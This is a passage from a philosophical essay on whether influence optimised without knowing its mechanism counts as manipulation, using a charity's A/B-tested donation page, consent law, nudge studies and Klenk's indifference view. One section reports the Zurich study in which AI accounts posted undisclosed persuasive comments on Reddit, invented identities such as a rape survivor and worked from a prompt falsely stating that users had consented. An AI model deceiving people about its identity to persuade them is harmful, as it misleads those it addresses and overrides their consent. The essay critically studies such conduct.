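Martin and Strudler reject the first step. They imagine that scientists have secretly removed a man's brain and put it in a vat, where he goes on "choosing" pancakes every morning. The choice seems justified to him, but he has no mouth and there are no pancakes. They conclude that the deeper the factual error behind a choice, the less the choice expresses the person's preferences, unless the error is the person's own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. They also point out that when people trust someone, they let that person's word settle part of their decision. When Johannes, the seducer in a Kierkegaard story, lies to Cordelia about his intentions, he misuses a power she gave him.

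Their reply works well for the misread monthly gift, because the donor is wrong about what she is agreeing to and relied on the charity to tell her clearly. The reply is weaker for the eye-catching feature, which needn't give anyone a false belief. Buss's argument is stronger there, since the donor chose to give, knew what she was giving and may be glad that she did. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock go further and argue that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. They hold that only empirical research can show whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

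But courtship differs from the charity's website in ways that help explain why people welcome one and distrust the other. Each person in a courtship usually knows roughly what the other is doing, and either can do the same or stop. The charity can compare thousands of approaches on thousands of visitors, while each visitor sees one page and knows nothing about the others. Patricia Greenspan argues that the problem with manipulation is that it sets up unfair terms of social exchange. Buss shows that hidden influence can be good, but her best examples depend on a relationship whose terms both people more or less accept.

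### Four things a person can agree to

A smoker named Dora signs up for a service that sends text messages to help people quit. A program tries different messages and learns which ones keep its users from smoking. Dora could agree to any of the following:

- *Being influenced.* She wants the service to change her behaviour.
- *A method.* She accepts that a program will experiment with messages and use what works.
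- *A particular message.* She could approve each text before it is sent, though this would probably ruin the effect.
- *A mechanism.* She could agree that the messages may work by, say, making her feel ashamed.

Agreeing to one of these doesn't commit Dora to the next. If the program discovers that users quit when falsely told they have a shadow on their lungs, she can object that she agreed to the search but not to lies. She can't agree specifically to a mechanism nobody knows, but she can agree to an unknown one within limits, for example by accepting whatever works as long as every message is true and the service checks that users aren't becoming depressed.

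Ware doubts that this kind of agreement settles the matter. People may approve of the results of manipulation, he writes, and may even want others to keep them unaware of how it works, but it doesn't follow that they approve of the process. He thinks people always judge a process negatively when it prevents someone from acting as a self-determining agent. That seems too strong in Dora's case. She chose the service because she doesn't trust herself when someone offers her a cigarette, and arranging for help in advance is one way of governing her own life.

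The charity's visitors are in a much weaker position. They accept, at most, that a charity will ask them for money if they open its page. They haven't agreed to take part in a search, and they have set no limits on what it may find.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors regularly give patients drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Lithium has been a standard treatment for bipolar disorder for decades, yet according to its American prescribing information, nobody knows how it stabilises mood. Patients can still validly consent to taking it.

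Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her doctor did not tell her of a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. They did get stuck, and the baby was severely injured. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to ensure that patients are aware of any material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it. The court did not require doctors to explain how a treatment works.

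*The Belmont Report* (1979), which underlies American rules on research with human subjects, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must explain their procedures, purposes, risks and expected benefits, and a person's agreement must be free of coercion and undue influence. The report allows researchers to withhold some information if this is truly necessary for the study, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling the participants afterwards.

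Patients can consent to taking lithium, even though nobody understands why it works, because they can learn quite a lot about what it does. Doctors can tell them how likely it is to help, what it may do to their kidneys and thyroid, and which blood tests will give early warning. People could presumably consent to a message that nobody understands if they were told as much about its effects. But the charity knows only the number of sign-ups and has not looked for side effects, so it couldn't meet the medical standard of giving donors the information that a reasonable donor would ask for.

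### An optimised consent screen

Lithium also differs from an influence on choice in a way that better information would not change. Patients consent to lithium before they take it, so the drug doesn't cause their consent, whereas an influence on choice can affect a person's decision to agree to it.

Suppose a shopping site asks visitors for permission to track them and adapt its pages to what it learns. With a plain screen, 500 of every 1,000 visitors accept. The site then optimises the screen for acceptances, and the number rises to 800, though nobody knows why. If everyone who would have accepted the plain screen also accepts the new one, 300 of the 800 agreed because of the new screen. The site can't tell which 300 they are, and it can't use their acceptance to justify the screen's influence on them, because that influence produced the acceptance.

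Asking permission to optimise the consent screen wouldn't help if the site optimised that request as well. At some point the site has to make a request that it hasn't chosen for its power to get a yes. Every screen needs a layout, and no layout is perfectly neutral, but a site can still avoid selecting one for the number of people who accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point in reply to a defence of nudges, using the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

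*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, reports a small field experiment in which 40 people saw different consent notices as they browsed the web. Moving the option to refuse off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. This effect is easy to explain, since refusing took more effort. European law requires such consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and agreement that depends on how hard it is to find the refuse button is a poor example of that.

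Optimisation can improve consent, for example if the new screen gets more acceptances because people finally understand that the site will not sell their data. Some writers on research ethics hold that manipulation invalidates the consent it produces only when it is deceptive, though other kinds still show a lack of respect. On that view, the site needs to know whether the 800 understood what they were accepting. It could ask a random sample of them to say what they had agreed to. This test would miss people who understood the terms and clicked "accept" out of exhaustion, but it would catch the most serious failures.

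The timing matters less when someone agrees beforehand, as Dora did. Patients, for example, consent to an anaesthetic that will soon make them unable to choose anything. They need to decide before the influence begins, and there must be some way for it to end. If Dora's service started selecting messages that discouraged users from leaving, her original agreement would become a steadily weaker defence, because the service would be interfering with her ability to withdraw it.

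### Facebook's experiment on emotion

In January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For some users, each positive post by a friend had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded. For others, the same applied to negative posts. Control groups had posts left out at random.

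People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The individual effects were tiny, but the researchers calculated that at Facebook's scale even the smallest would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

The researchers called this emotional contagion, but they had counted words without measuring moods. People may have felt worse after reading gloomier feeds. They may also have picked up their friends' vocabulary, or thought it tactless to post holiday photographs among bad news. So this experiment, too, established an effect but not its mechanism.

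The public objections were mostly about consent. The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. Kashmir Hill of *Forbes* then reported that Facebook had added "research" to the uses listed in that policy four months after the experiment. The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an expression of concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human research.

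At best, users had agreed to let Facebook select their posts. They had not agreed to a selection designed to test whether it would change how they expressed emotion, and nobody told them afterwards that they had been included. Facebook's defenders could point out that its ordinary ranking of posts also affected people's emotions, without an experiment to find out how. This defence has some merit, since Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) that people often disapprove of randomly comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. But users' consent to the ordinary ranking was no better, so comparing it with the experiment may count against both.

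### Zurich's experiment on persuasion

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum. Members post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. Some comments used only the member's post. Others also used the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from earlier posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

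The researchers reported in a draft of their results that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. They hadn't told members that the accounts were automated. Some accounts claimed experiences that no program could have had, such as being a male survivor of rape, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The instructions for the model that guessed users' personal details falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

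The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 after the researchers disclosed it to them. They objected that the researchers had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments and had experimented on people who hadn't agreed to it. They added that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from the same forum without posting there. Reddit's chief lawyer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it and that the study would have been impossible if members had known about it. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

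Members of this forum had agreed to much more than Facebook's users. They had asked strangers to change their minds by arguing with them. But they hadn't agreed to argue with a program that used information about their backgrounds and made up a background for itself. This omission is serious because readers give more weight to a rape survivor's account than to the same words from a program. Recognizing the problem didn't require a full explanation of why the comments were so persuasive, since anyone who knew that a program was writing them could see that it was lying about its identity.

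### Telling people about a nudge

Strudler's condition suggests a test. If an influence works only because people are unaware of it, telling them about it should remove the effect. Several experiments have run this test on nudges.

George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document about the treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default that favoured either prolonging life or comfort. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still affected choices in both groups. Floor Kroese and colleagues (2016) moved healthier snacks next to the till in Dutch railway station shops, and in one shop added a sign explaining that this was meant to help people choose healthily.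 Sales of the healthier snacks rose with and without the sign.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, a recent review by Hendrik Bruns, Adrien Fillon and colleagues, combined the results of many such studies and did not find that openness generally makes nudges weaker. The reviewers also called for more varied research, since much of the evidence comes from a narrow range of nudges, especially defaults. Openness may change the effect of a reward schedule or an altered photograph differently.

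These results are good news for operators who worry that being honest about an influence will weaken it, but less clearly good news for targets. If a default still works after people have heard about it, it doesn't depend on their ignorance, so Strudler's condition no longer gives a reason to call it manipulative. But people who know about the default may be no better able to resist it, as in Zaire's case. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Klenk quotes, finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertising can manipulate people without deceiving them.

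The experiments alone don't show which of these interpretations is right. A person who keeps the default after a warning may think it is a sensible recommendation, or may simply not bother to change it. Asking people whether they had wanted to resist the nudge and failed would help. If many had, openness would have kept the nudge from counting as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition without restoring the control that the definition is meant to protect.

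An unexplained influence adds a further limit, because the charity can tell visitors only about the search and its purpose. If the effect survives that notice, it doesn't depend on visitors being unaware of the search, but it might still depend on their being unaware of something more specific. For example, someone could read the whole notice and still click without seeing the word "monthly".

### Hidden influence, consent and the sign-up page

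If the new page works by making the terms clearer, the charity has little reason to worry under the hidden-influence view. Readers know what they are weighing, even if they don't know which layout change helped them see it. Only a very literal reading of Ware's condition about understanding would count against the page.

The misread monthly gift meets Strudler's condition, because the page gets the extra sign-ups only as long as donors don't notice how it has affected their reading. It is less clear whether the case meets Susser and colleagues' definition. A donor who suspected a problem could find the word "monthly" in a few seconds, so the influence may not have been hard to discover. And if the concealment has to be intentional, the charity isn't manipulating anyone until its staff learn about the misreading and keep quiet.

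Visitors can see the eye-catching feature but not its effect on them, and they would struggle to discover that effect by thinking about their decision. The influence therefore looks covert, though again nobody meant it to be. A frank notice about the search might change that verdict without changing any clicks, so anyone who thinks the clicks themselves are the problem has good reason to look for a different definition.

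Consent to the gift divides the cases in another way, although no visitor in any of the three versions agreed to take part in the charity's search. Donors who understood the terms validly agreed to give every month, while those who misread them agreed only to a single payment, and the charity owes them the rest of their money back. Donors who responded to the button validly agreed if they knew what they were giving and could easily have declined, even if nobody ever finds out why the button caught their eye.

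## The view that manipulation is influence without care for reasons

The charity can't say why its winning page works, but it knows that it chose the page by trying thousands and keeping the one with the most sign-ups. Some philosophers think this is enough to judge the charity, because they hold that people manipulate others when they choose a way of influencing them because it works, without caring whether it shows them any reason to go along.

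Claudia Mills's remark about causal levers comes close to this idea. All that matters about a lever is whether it moves the load. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mills adds that manipulators may find bad reasons as useful as good ones, or more useful.

Mills still requires manipulators to know that their reasons are bad, but Marcia Baron holds that someone can manipulate others by combining an aim with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". Her standard covers a charity director who suspects that the winning layout misleads people but would rather not find out. But lawyers usually call people reckless only if they know of a risk and take it anyway. A director who has never thought about what readers understand isn't reckless in that sense, though Michael Klenk's account covers her as well.

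### From careless to indifferent influence

In his early papers, Klenk called manipulation careless influence. According to Klenk, someone acts manipulatively towards a target if and only if they:

- aim to get the target to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- disregard whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The charity wants people to sign up, and its method is the winning page. The first condition excludes accidental influence. The second concerns the method, not the goal. For example, a parent who makes a game of putting on a coat may care a great deal that the child has a reason to wear one, but isn't trying to show the child that reason. Klenk would count this as manipulation, though he suspects that such influence is often permissible.

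Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, explains that a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act on the reasons they have because they recognise them. It needn't be an argument, since a picture or a show of emotion can also do this. The same paper calls manipulation negligent influence and replaces the idea of disregard with two tests. An influencer who fails either one is manipulating the target:

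- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
- The method does reveal reasons to the target.

Under the second test, a doctor who tries to explain an operation but only confuses the patient would be manipulating her. Klenk (2023) disagrees, and holds in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* that a sincere but unsuccessful attempt to reveal reasons isn't manipulative. By then he had adopted the name "indifference view", because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. On this view, manipulation is purposeful influence by a method that the influencer did not choose in order to reveal reasons.

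The same method can therefore be manipulative or not, depending on why someone chose it. In one of Klenk's examples, an organisation makes a video to explain its algorithm. The video is manipulative if the organisation chose that format to win favour with users, but not if it did so because people learn well from video. Klenk tentatively suggests that for influence not to be manipulative, the aim of revealing reasons must be a robust cause of the choice, one that would have led to the same method in a range of other circumstances. That aim needn't be the only motive, or even the main one.

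### Indifference built into a procedure

Most of the other accounts need some information about what happened in the donors' minds or what the staff hoped would happen there. Klenk's needs only the rule by which the charity chose its page:

chosen page = the page p with the highest s(p),

where s(p) is the share of visitors who sign up. Let r(p) stand for how well a page reveals reasons for or against giving. The rule doesn't mention r(p). If a clear page brings in 52 sign-ups per 1,000 visitors and a misleading one brings in 53, the misleading page wins.

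Klenk's view therefore most directly implies that unexplained influence can be manipulation. Selecting purely on effect builds indifference to reasons into the procedure. If the staff discovered the mechanism, they would learn something about r(p), but they would still have chosen the page by a rule that did not take r(p) into account.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses software that runs A/B tests and automatically puts the winning design on the live site. A website owner who switches this feature on may only want sales, but the winning design may include a dark pattern, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. Klenk thinks the owner could then be said to act manipulatively, because they don't care how the design works. His definition doesn't require a dark pattern, since the owner would have been just as indifferent if the winning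 design had been clear.

Even fraudsters are often indifferent in this way. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, points out that few of them deceive people for the sake of it. Someone who uses AI to fake a message from a distressed relative wants the money and lies because it works.

### The page that only became clearer

It would be surprising if the charity had manipulated the donors in version (a), who signed up because they finally understood the terms. Yet Klenk accepts that an attempt to achieve some end other than revealing reasons is manipulative even if it happens to reveal them. He gives a similar verdict on a politician who doesn't care about the environment but offers voters good arguments for protecting it because such arguments win votes.

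Klenk defends this by comparing manipulation with deception. A deceiver can accidentally lead someone to a true belief and still be a deceiver. But a deceiver tries to cause a false belief, while the charity isn't trying to cause any particular belief. Klenk also compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it's true. This comparison fits the charity better, since people can bullshit and happen to be right. Even so, a listener who ends up with a true belief has little to complain about, and so do donors who understood the terms.

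Read literally, the negligence version of the account doesn't even produce the verdict Klenk wants. In version (a), the page brings in the extra sign-ups by making the terms clearer. If it hadn't done so, it would have scored about 40 and the program would have dropped it. The charity therefore passes the first test, and it passes the second because the page does reveal reasons. The politician also passes, provided that bad arguments would have lost her the votes. To count either of them as manipulative, Klenk has to hold the effect constant and point out that the charity would have kept an unclear page that also brought in 52 sign-ups.

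The functional reading of purpose, which Klenk uses for machines, raises the same difficulty. This page won because its terms are clear, so it is arguably on the website because it reveals reasons, even though nobody intended it to.

Klenk also replies that manipulation is a morally neutral category, so calling the charity manipulative leaves open whether it did anything wrong. He accepts that the category includes many ordinary sales, because sellers rarely set out to reveal reasons to buyers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to neutral definitions in general because people usually call an influence manipulative partly to criticise it. A neutral definition also doesn't settle which manipulation is wrong.

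The second, more helpful reply relies on Klenk's distinction between manipulative and manipulated behaviour. The indifference view defines only manipulative behaviour, so the charity could act manipulatively towards donors who were not manipulated. Driving through a red light at an empty crossing is likewise dangerous driving even though it endangers no one, so this is less odd than it sounds. The charity followed the same procedure in all three versions, and got the clear page instead of the misread one only by luck.

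So the view may still work as a criticism of how the charity chose its page, but version (a) shows that it can't replace an account of what happened to the donors. Klenk's definition wouldn't help a charity decide whom to refund, because it doesn't distinguish donors who understood the terms from donors who misread them.

### A health service that sends whatever works

Suppose a health service tests many vaccine reminders and sends everyone whichever gets the most people vaccinated. Unlike the charity, it wants to benefit its targets and has good evidence that most of them have reason to get the vaccine. Neither fact makes it less manipulative by Klenk's definition because, like the parent with the coat, the service cares that people have a reason but not whether its method shows them that reason. It would send a false rumour of a shortage if that got the most people vaccinated.

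Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, says that influence with good ends, such as healthier behaviour, may still use manipulative means, and that ethical problems remain if it bypasses people's reasoning or consent. But he has also suggested that the benefits of a public health campaign might outweigh the manipulation it involves, and he leaves open whether such trade-offs are legitimate.

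The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways in which manipulation might be justified. The first is that manipulation always counts against an action, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The second is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which disappears in some situations. The difference would matter if two reminders worked equally well, one giving the clinic's opening hours and the other playing on embarrassment. The service would have a moral reason to send the opening hours on the first approach, but might have no such reason on the second if the presumption had disappeared. Most people would probably want the service to send the opening hours, which favours the first approach.

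Many reminders are fairly harmless. Someone who meant to get vaccinated and forgot already knows her reasons, and a plain text message helps her act on them. That message reveals reasons by Klenk's broad standard. A service that chose it purely for its results would still be acting manipulatively, but she would have little to object to.

### Honest candidates and unknown mechanisms

Not knowing why a message works is different from not caring whether it gives people reasons. Suppose a second health service limits its program to messages that are true and relevant to the decision. One tells patients that the vaccine is free, another that the visit takes ten minutes, and a third how many people their age went to hospital with flu last winter. A nurse and several patients check every message before the test. The ten-minute message does best, and nobody knows why. It may reassure people who can't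 take time off work, make the injection sound less serious, or contain a number that catches the eye.

This service follows a different rule:

chosen message = the message m in H with the highest s(m),

where H is the set of messages that passed the check and s(m) is now the share of patients who get vaccinated. The program still ranks messages by effect alone, but people have first limited what it can choose.

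The two services act differently when the honest message is less effective. Suppose the false rumour of a shortage would lead to 40 extra vaccinations per 1,000 patients, while the best honest message would lead to 25. The first service sends the rumour. The second sends the honest message and forgoes 15 vaccinations per 1,000, which is good evidence that it cares about more than the result. Its concern for reasons also seems robust enough to meet Klenk's tentative standard, since it would exclude the rumour however many vaccinations the rumour produced.

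An operator can show this kind of care while pursuing its own interests. In Klenk's example, a marketer puts up a poster that accurately describes the benefits of a new medicine. The marketer needn't care about every viewer's goals to avoid manipulating them. Klenk uses the case against the rival proposal that manipulation is a lack of concern for whether the change is reasonable for the target. The charity could likewise limit its program to honest pages and still want as many sign-ups as possible.

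But checking that each sentence is true is not enough, as the misread monthly gift shows. Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from what a message leaves out.

A large search makes this harder. Suppose one true message in 1,000 is misleading in a way that the nurse misses, and that misleading messages get better results. A program that compares five messages will probably encounter none of these, but one that compares 10,000 will encounter about ten and tend to choose one of them. An operator who cares about reasons therefore has to look again at the message the program chooses.

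The accounts differ if the second health service sends a misleading message despite its efforts. On the indifference view, the service hasn't manipulated anyone, because it sincerely tried to give people reasons. On Noggle's account, a patient who books an appointment because she misunderstood the message has been manipulated, however careful the service was.

### Who has to care

The company that designed the optimiser, the operator that uses it, and the program itself might each be indifferent. Klenk asks whose motives count when an organisation influences people, but doesn't fully answer. He notes that philosophers disagree about whether organisations have intentions, and suggests that it may be easier to identify the function of an influence.

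The two health services may use the same ranking software, and neither program takes account of reasons. Judging the second service by its program alone gives the wrong result, because the people who decide what the program may rank do care about reasons. To find out whether anyone has been indifferent, an investigator has to examine the whole arrangement, including the list of candidates, the measure of success and any review of the winner.

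The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that an algorithm could be manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent it from treating users in manipulative ways. This view has the advantage of blaming a person who could have acted differently. For example, someone who sells software that tests page designs and publishes the winner without review can foresee that it will sometimes publish dark patterns.

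But negligence and indifference are different faults. A designer who cares deeply about users may still be negligent in testing the software, and one who cares nothing for them may test it thoroughly because an insurer insists. The proposal also refers to "manipulative ways" of dealing with users, so it needs a separate account of what those are. Noggle's account could supply one, in which case the designer would have to take reasonable care that the software doesn't work by causing mistakes.

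A designer also can't do everything. The company that wrote the charity's optimiser may never have seen the donation terms, and can't know that the word "monthly" matters. The company can make it easy to exclude candidates and can require someone to approve the winner, but the charity has to use those controls.

### Whether generative AI always manipulates

The indifference view may class too much as manipulation when applied to AI. Klenk once suggested that most AI systems might be unable to aim at revealing reasons, because they don't understand causes, let alone what a reason is. In that case, almost everything they said to influence people would be manipulative. Klenk later acknowledged the risk that generative AI would count as necessarily manipulative, and wrote that this "would not be at all helpful", because it would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

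The functional reading avoids this problem, since a system can have a function without understanding it. If developers build a medical assistant to set out the considerations for and against a treatment, and keep the version that does this best, then revealing reasons is part of the assistant's function. A sales assistant doesn't have that function if its developers kept whichever version sold the most. Klenk's 2025 chapter still leaves open whether a system that merely simulates understanding can ever permissibly influence people for their own good.

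Another criticism, from Franke, links Klenk's view to the pursuit of positive liberty, which means being governed by one's own reason rather than simply being left alone. Critics of positive liberty have long feared that rulers will claim to know what people would rationally want and then impose it on them. In *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, Klenk (2024) denies that the indifference view depends on positive liberty, and argues that it wouldn't carry this danger even if it did.

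Klenk's denial is plausible as far as the definition goes, because an operator has to try to show people reasons but needn't make them act on those reasons. The worry is stronger if a government enforces the definition, because officials would have to decide what counts as a reason to give to a charity or refuse a vaccine.

The view is hard to apply in any case. Klenk proposes, as an initial idea, comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference might indicate indifference to reasons. The charity could try this by asking a writer to explain the offer as clearly as possible, then comparing the result with the winning page. But there are many ways to explain an offer well, so a difference might mean little. And the page in version (a) might closely resemble the writer's, in which case the comparison would reveal no indifference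 even though the page is manipulative by Klenk's definition.

The finished text is often poor evidence too. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. Similarly, a nurse and an optimiser could produce the same vaccine reminder. The nurse might write it because patients had asked about opening hours, while the optimiser might select it because it scored best. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need to know what instructions the optimiser received and which messages it was allowed to try.

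## Whether ignorance of the mechanism makes influence illegitimate

A charity director has to decide whether to keep the winning page before philosophers agree on what manipulation is, but she may not need a definition. She wants to know whether the influence is legitimate, which depends on whether the page wrongs the people it affects and whether the charity has good enough grounds for using it. An influence can fail either test without being manipulation, and some philosophers think that arguing about the word distracts from these questions.

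### Doing without the label

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. She writes that its wrong is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), by which she means people's rights against interference.

*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024), a reply to Gibert, describes several of her examples. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the price of a suit makes him willing to pay more for a tie. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe until the opponent makes risky, bad plays. Both make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither wrongs that person. In another example, Molly wants to date Tom, who is not tall. She tells him truthfully that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men,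 hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert thinks Molly does wrong Tom, because he has a right not to be misled.

On Gibert's view, the misread monthly gift is wrong for the same reason, and perhaps also because the charity takes money donors never agreed to give. Donors who understood the clearer terms have no such complaint. Anyone who objects to the eye-catching button has to say which right it infringes. Ignorance of the mechanism makes no difference unless people have a right not to be influenced in ways nobody understands. If an optimiser had discovered that showing suits first sells more ties, and nobody in the shop could explain why, the customer would be in the same position as before.

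Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of these rights, so she seems to produce a right whenever a case needs one. Such a theory would also have to forbid misleading people while allowing others to manipulate them, which Parmer thinks would be very hard to defend. Parmer also notes that many people do object to sharp tactics in sales and in court. Where such tactics are acceptable, the reason may be that competitors have accepted certain conventions, and manipulation could still be wrong by default. The charity's visitors haven't entered a competition, so the charity can't defend its page by appealing to such conventions. But Parmer's objection barely weakens Gibert's verdict on the misread gift, since people have good reason to believe in a right not to be charged for something they didn't agree to, whatever they think of her theory.

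Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a more modest approach, which is to find the feature of an influence that "sparks the charge of manipulation" and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. That feature is a false impression about money in the case of the misread gift, and in the case of the button it may be that people give without really deciding to. Nobody can say why any of the three versions of the page works, and Barnhill's approach lets us ask whether that feature is also objectionable in itself.

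Cohen, in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, keeps the label "manipulation" but gives it less moral weight. According to the Stanford entry, he thinks people see an influence as manipulation when it seems apt to describe it as operating someone like a machine. How apt the description is depends on the features in his cluster account, such as whether the influence exploits psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, affects the target in unwanted ways and departs from what people would expect in the situation.

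The charity's search fits the metaphor well, because the charity tried different pages and recorded the results, much as someone might press the buttons on an unfamiliar machine. Its ignorance makes the metaphor more apt in one respect, since a designer who knows why readers hesitate over the terms has at least considered the page from their point of view. But Cohen holds that manipulation is "not even typically bad", since people use it all the time to ease awkwardness and calm one another's insecurities. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen, 2025), he also rejects the claim that it necessarily shows disrespect. So even if the charity treated its visitors like a machine, we still need an explanation of why that was wrong.

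### The power to influence a population

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) discuss AI systems that collect people's data and use it to target attempts to change their behaviour. They think critics of these systems pay too much attention to individual encounters between a person and an algorithm. They mention companies that test messages on different groups and keep the most persuasive ones. In their view, persuasion can be objectionable, whether or not it counts as manipulation, when it conceals a fact that would make it less effective if people knew it. For example, people might resist an advertisement if they knew that others were seeing a very different message about the same product.

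Even so, they think most online advertising has little effect on any one person. They are more worried about what they call stochastic manipulation, which is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour but has a noticeable effect on a group. The charity's page affects visitors in this way, adding 12 sign-ups per 1,000 visitors and making no difference to most of the rest. The same effect on turnout among a million voters would add 12,000 votes, which could decide a close election.

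Benn and Lazar argue that an attempt to influence people shows each of them less disrespect when it has a low chance of success. It is therefore a less serious wrong even to those it does influence, although it affects their autonomy just as much. They mainly object that a few companies have acquired the power to influence whole populations without legitimate authority to use it. Individual consent does little to justify this power, because each person agrees separately to services whose effects depend on millions of others using them.

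Part of this complaint is about ignorance. People can't find out how the algorithms that shape their options work, both because intellectual property law protects the algorithms and because even their designers hardly understand them. Companies also know how effective their influence is, while everyone else has to guess. Benn and Lazar compare this to water that may contain a contaminant, when only one private company can test for it and that company doesn't share the results.

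However, understanding the mechanism probably would not make such power legitimate. A company that knew exactly why its messages moved voters could use the same mechanism elsewhere and might become more powerful. Publishing the explanation would help regulators and voters respond, but the company would still have no authority to steer an election. This kind of legitimacy depends more on whether the public can oversee those who use the influence than on whether anyone understands it.

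The argument also gives little reason to object to the charity, because a single donation page has hardly any power over the public. Donors who misread the terms still have a complaint, and it would be just as strong if the page had only ten visitors.

### An explanation that comes a day late

Perhaps influencing people through a mechanism nobody understands is wrong in itself, whatever the mechanism turns out to be. To test this, suppose the charity puts its page online on Monday. On Tuesday a psychologist works out exactly why it gets more sign-ups. The charity doesn't change the page, and new visitors see it on Wednesday.

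If ignorance is itself a wrong, the charity wronged Monday's visitors but not Wednesday's, which is hard to believe because the page affected both groups in the same way. If the psychologist finds that the page made the terms clearer, a Monday donor understood the offer and acted on it, so she has no more to complain about than a Wednesday donor. If the psychologist finds that people misread the terms, both groups have a complaint, like the donors who signed up before and after the charity's phone calls. Either way, the explanation reveals whether the influence had already wronged Monday's donors.

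Someone who drives home blindfolded does wrong even if nobody gets hurt, and being able to see the next day doesn't excuse the trip. A defender of the claim might offer this as a parallel, but the driver does wrong by exposing people to danger. Suppose that before Monday the charity had asked a large sample of test donors what they had agreed to, and nearly all of them understood the terms and still wanted to give. The charity still wouldn't understand the mechanism, but most of the danger would be gone, much as it is when a driver watches the road without knowing how the engine works.

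If influence were illegitimate whenever nobody understood its mechanism, then teachers who hold a class's attention and nurses who calm frightened patients would be acting illegitimately when nobody can say how they do it. Knowing the mechanism doesn't make influence legitimate either, since competent fraudsters know how their deceptions work.

### Answering for an influence

A better version of the claim is that people have a right to an explanation from whoever influences them. *The autonomous choice architect* (Mills and Sætra, 2022) examines a series of restaurants that arrange their menus to influence what customers order. In the simplest case, the owner arranges the menu by hand. In the next, an app switches to a different menu at five o'clock. In the last, a deep-learning system picks a menu for each customer to maximise long-term profit, and nobody at the restaurant or the software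 company can explain why a customer gets a particular menu.

Some writers think such systems create a "responsibility gap", because it seems unfair to blame people for machine actions that they couldn't anticipate or fully control. Mills and Sætra disagree. They argue that complexity only hides the people involved, who still:

- program the system,
- decide where and when to use it,
- tell it what to maximise,
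- choose which parts of the environment it may change, and
- shape the data it learns from.

The charity's staff made several of these decisions themselves. They listed the parts of the page that could vary and chose sign-ups as the measure of success. They are therefore responsible for the page, which includes taking it down and refunding donors if it misleads people. They aren't necessarily to blame for a misreading they couldn't have expected, since someone can control a program's settings without foreseeing what it will find. But each decision gave them a chance to be careful, for instance by keeping the layout of the terms off the list.

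Mills and Sætra also note that these systems can leave operators unable to tell people why they were nudged in a particular way. If people have a right to such an explanation, the charity owed its donors one and failed to give it, even if the page only made the terms clearer. Tuesday's discovery would then matter, because the charity could finally give Monday's donors the explanation. For that reason, this is the most plausible version of the claim that ignorance is a wrong.

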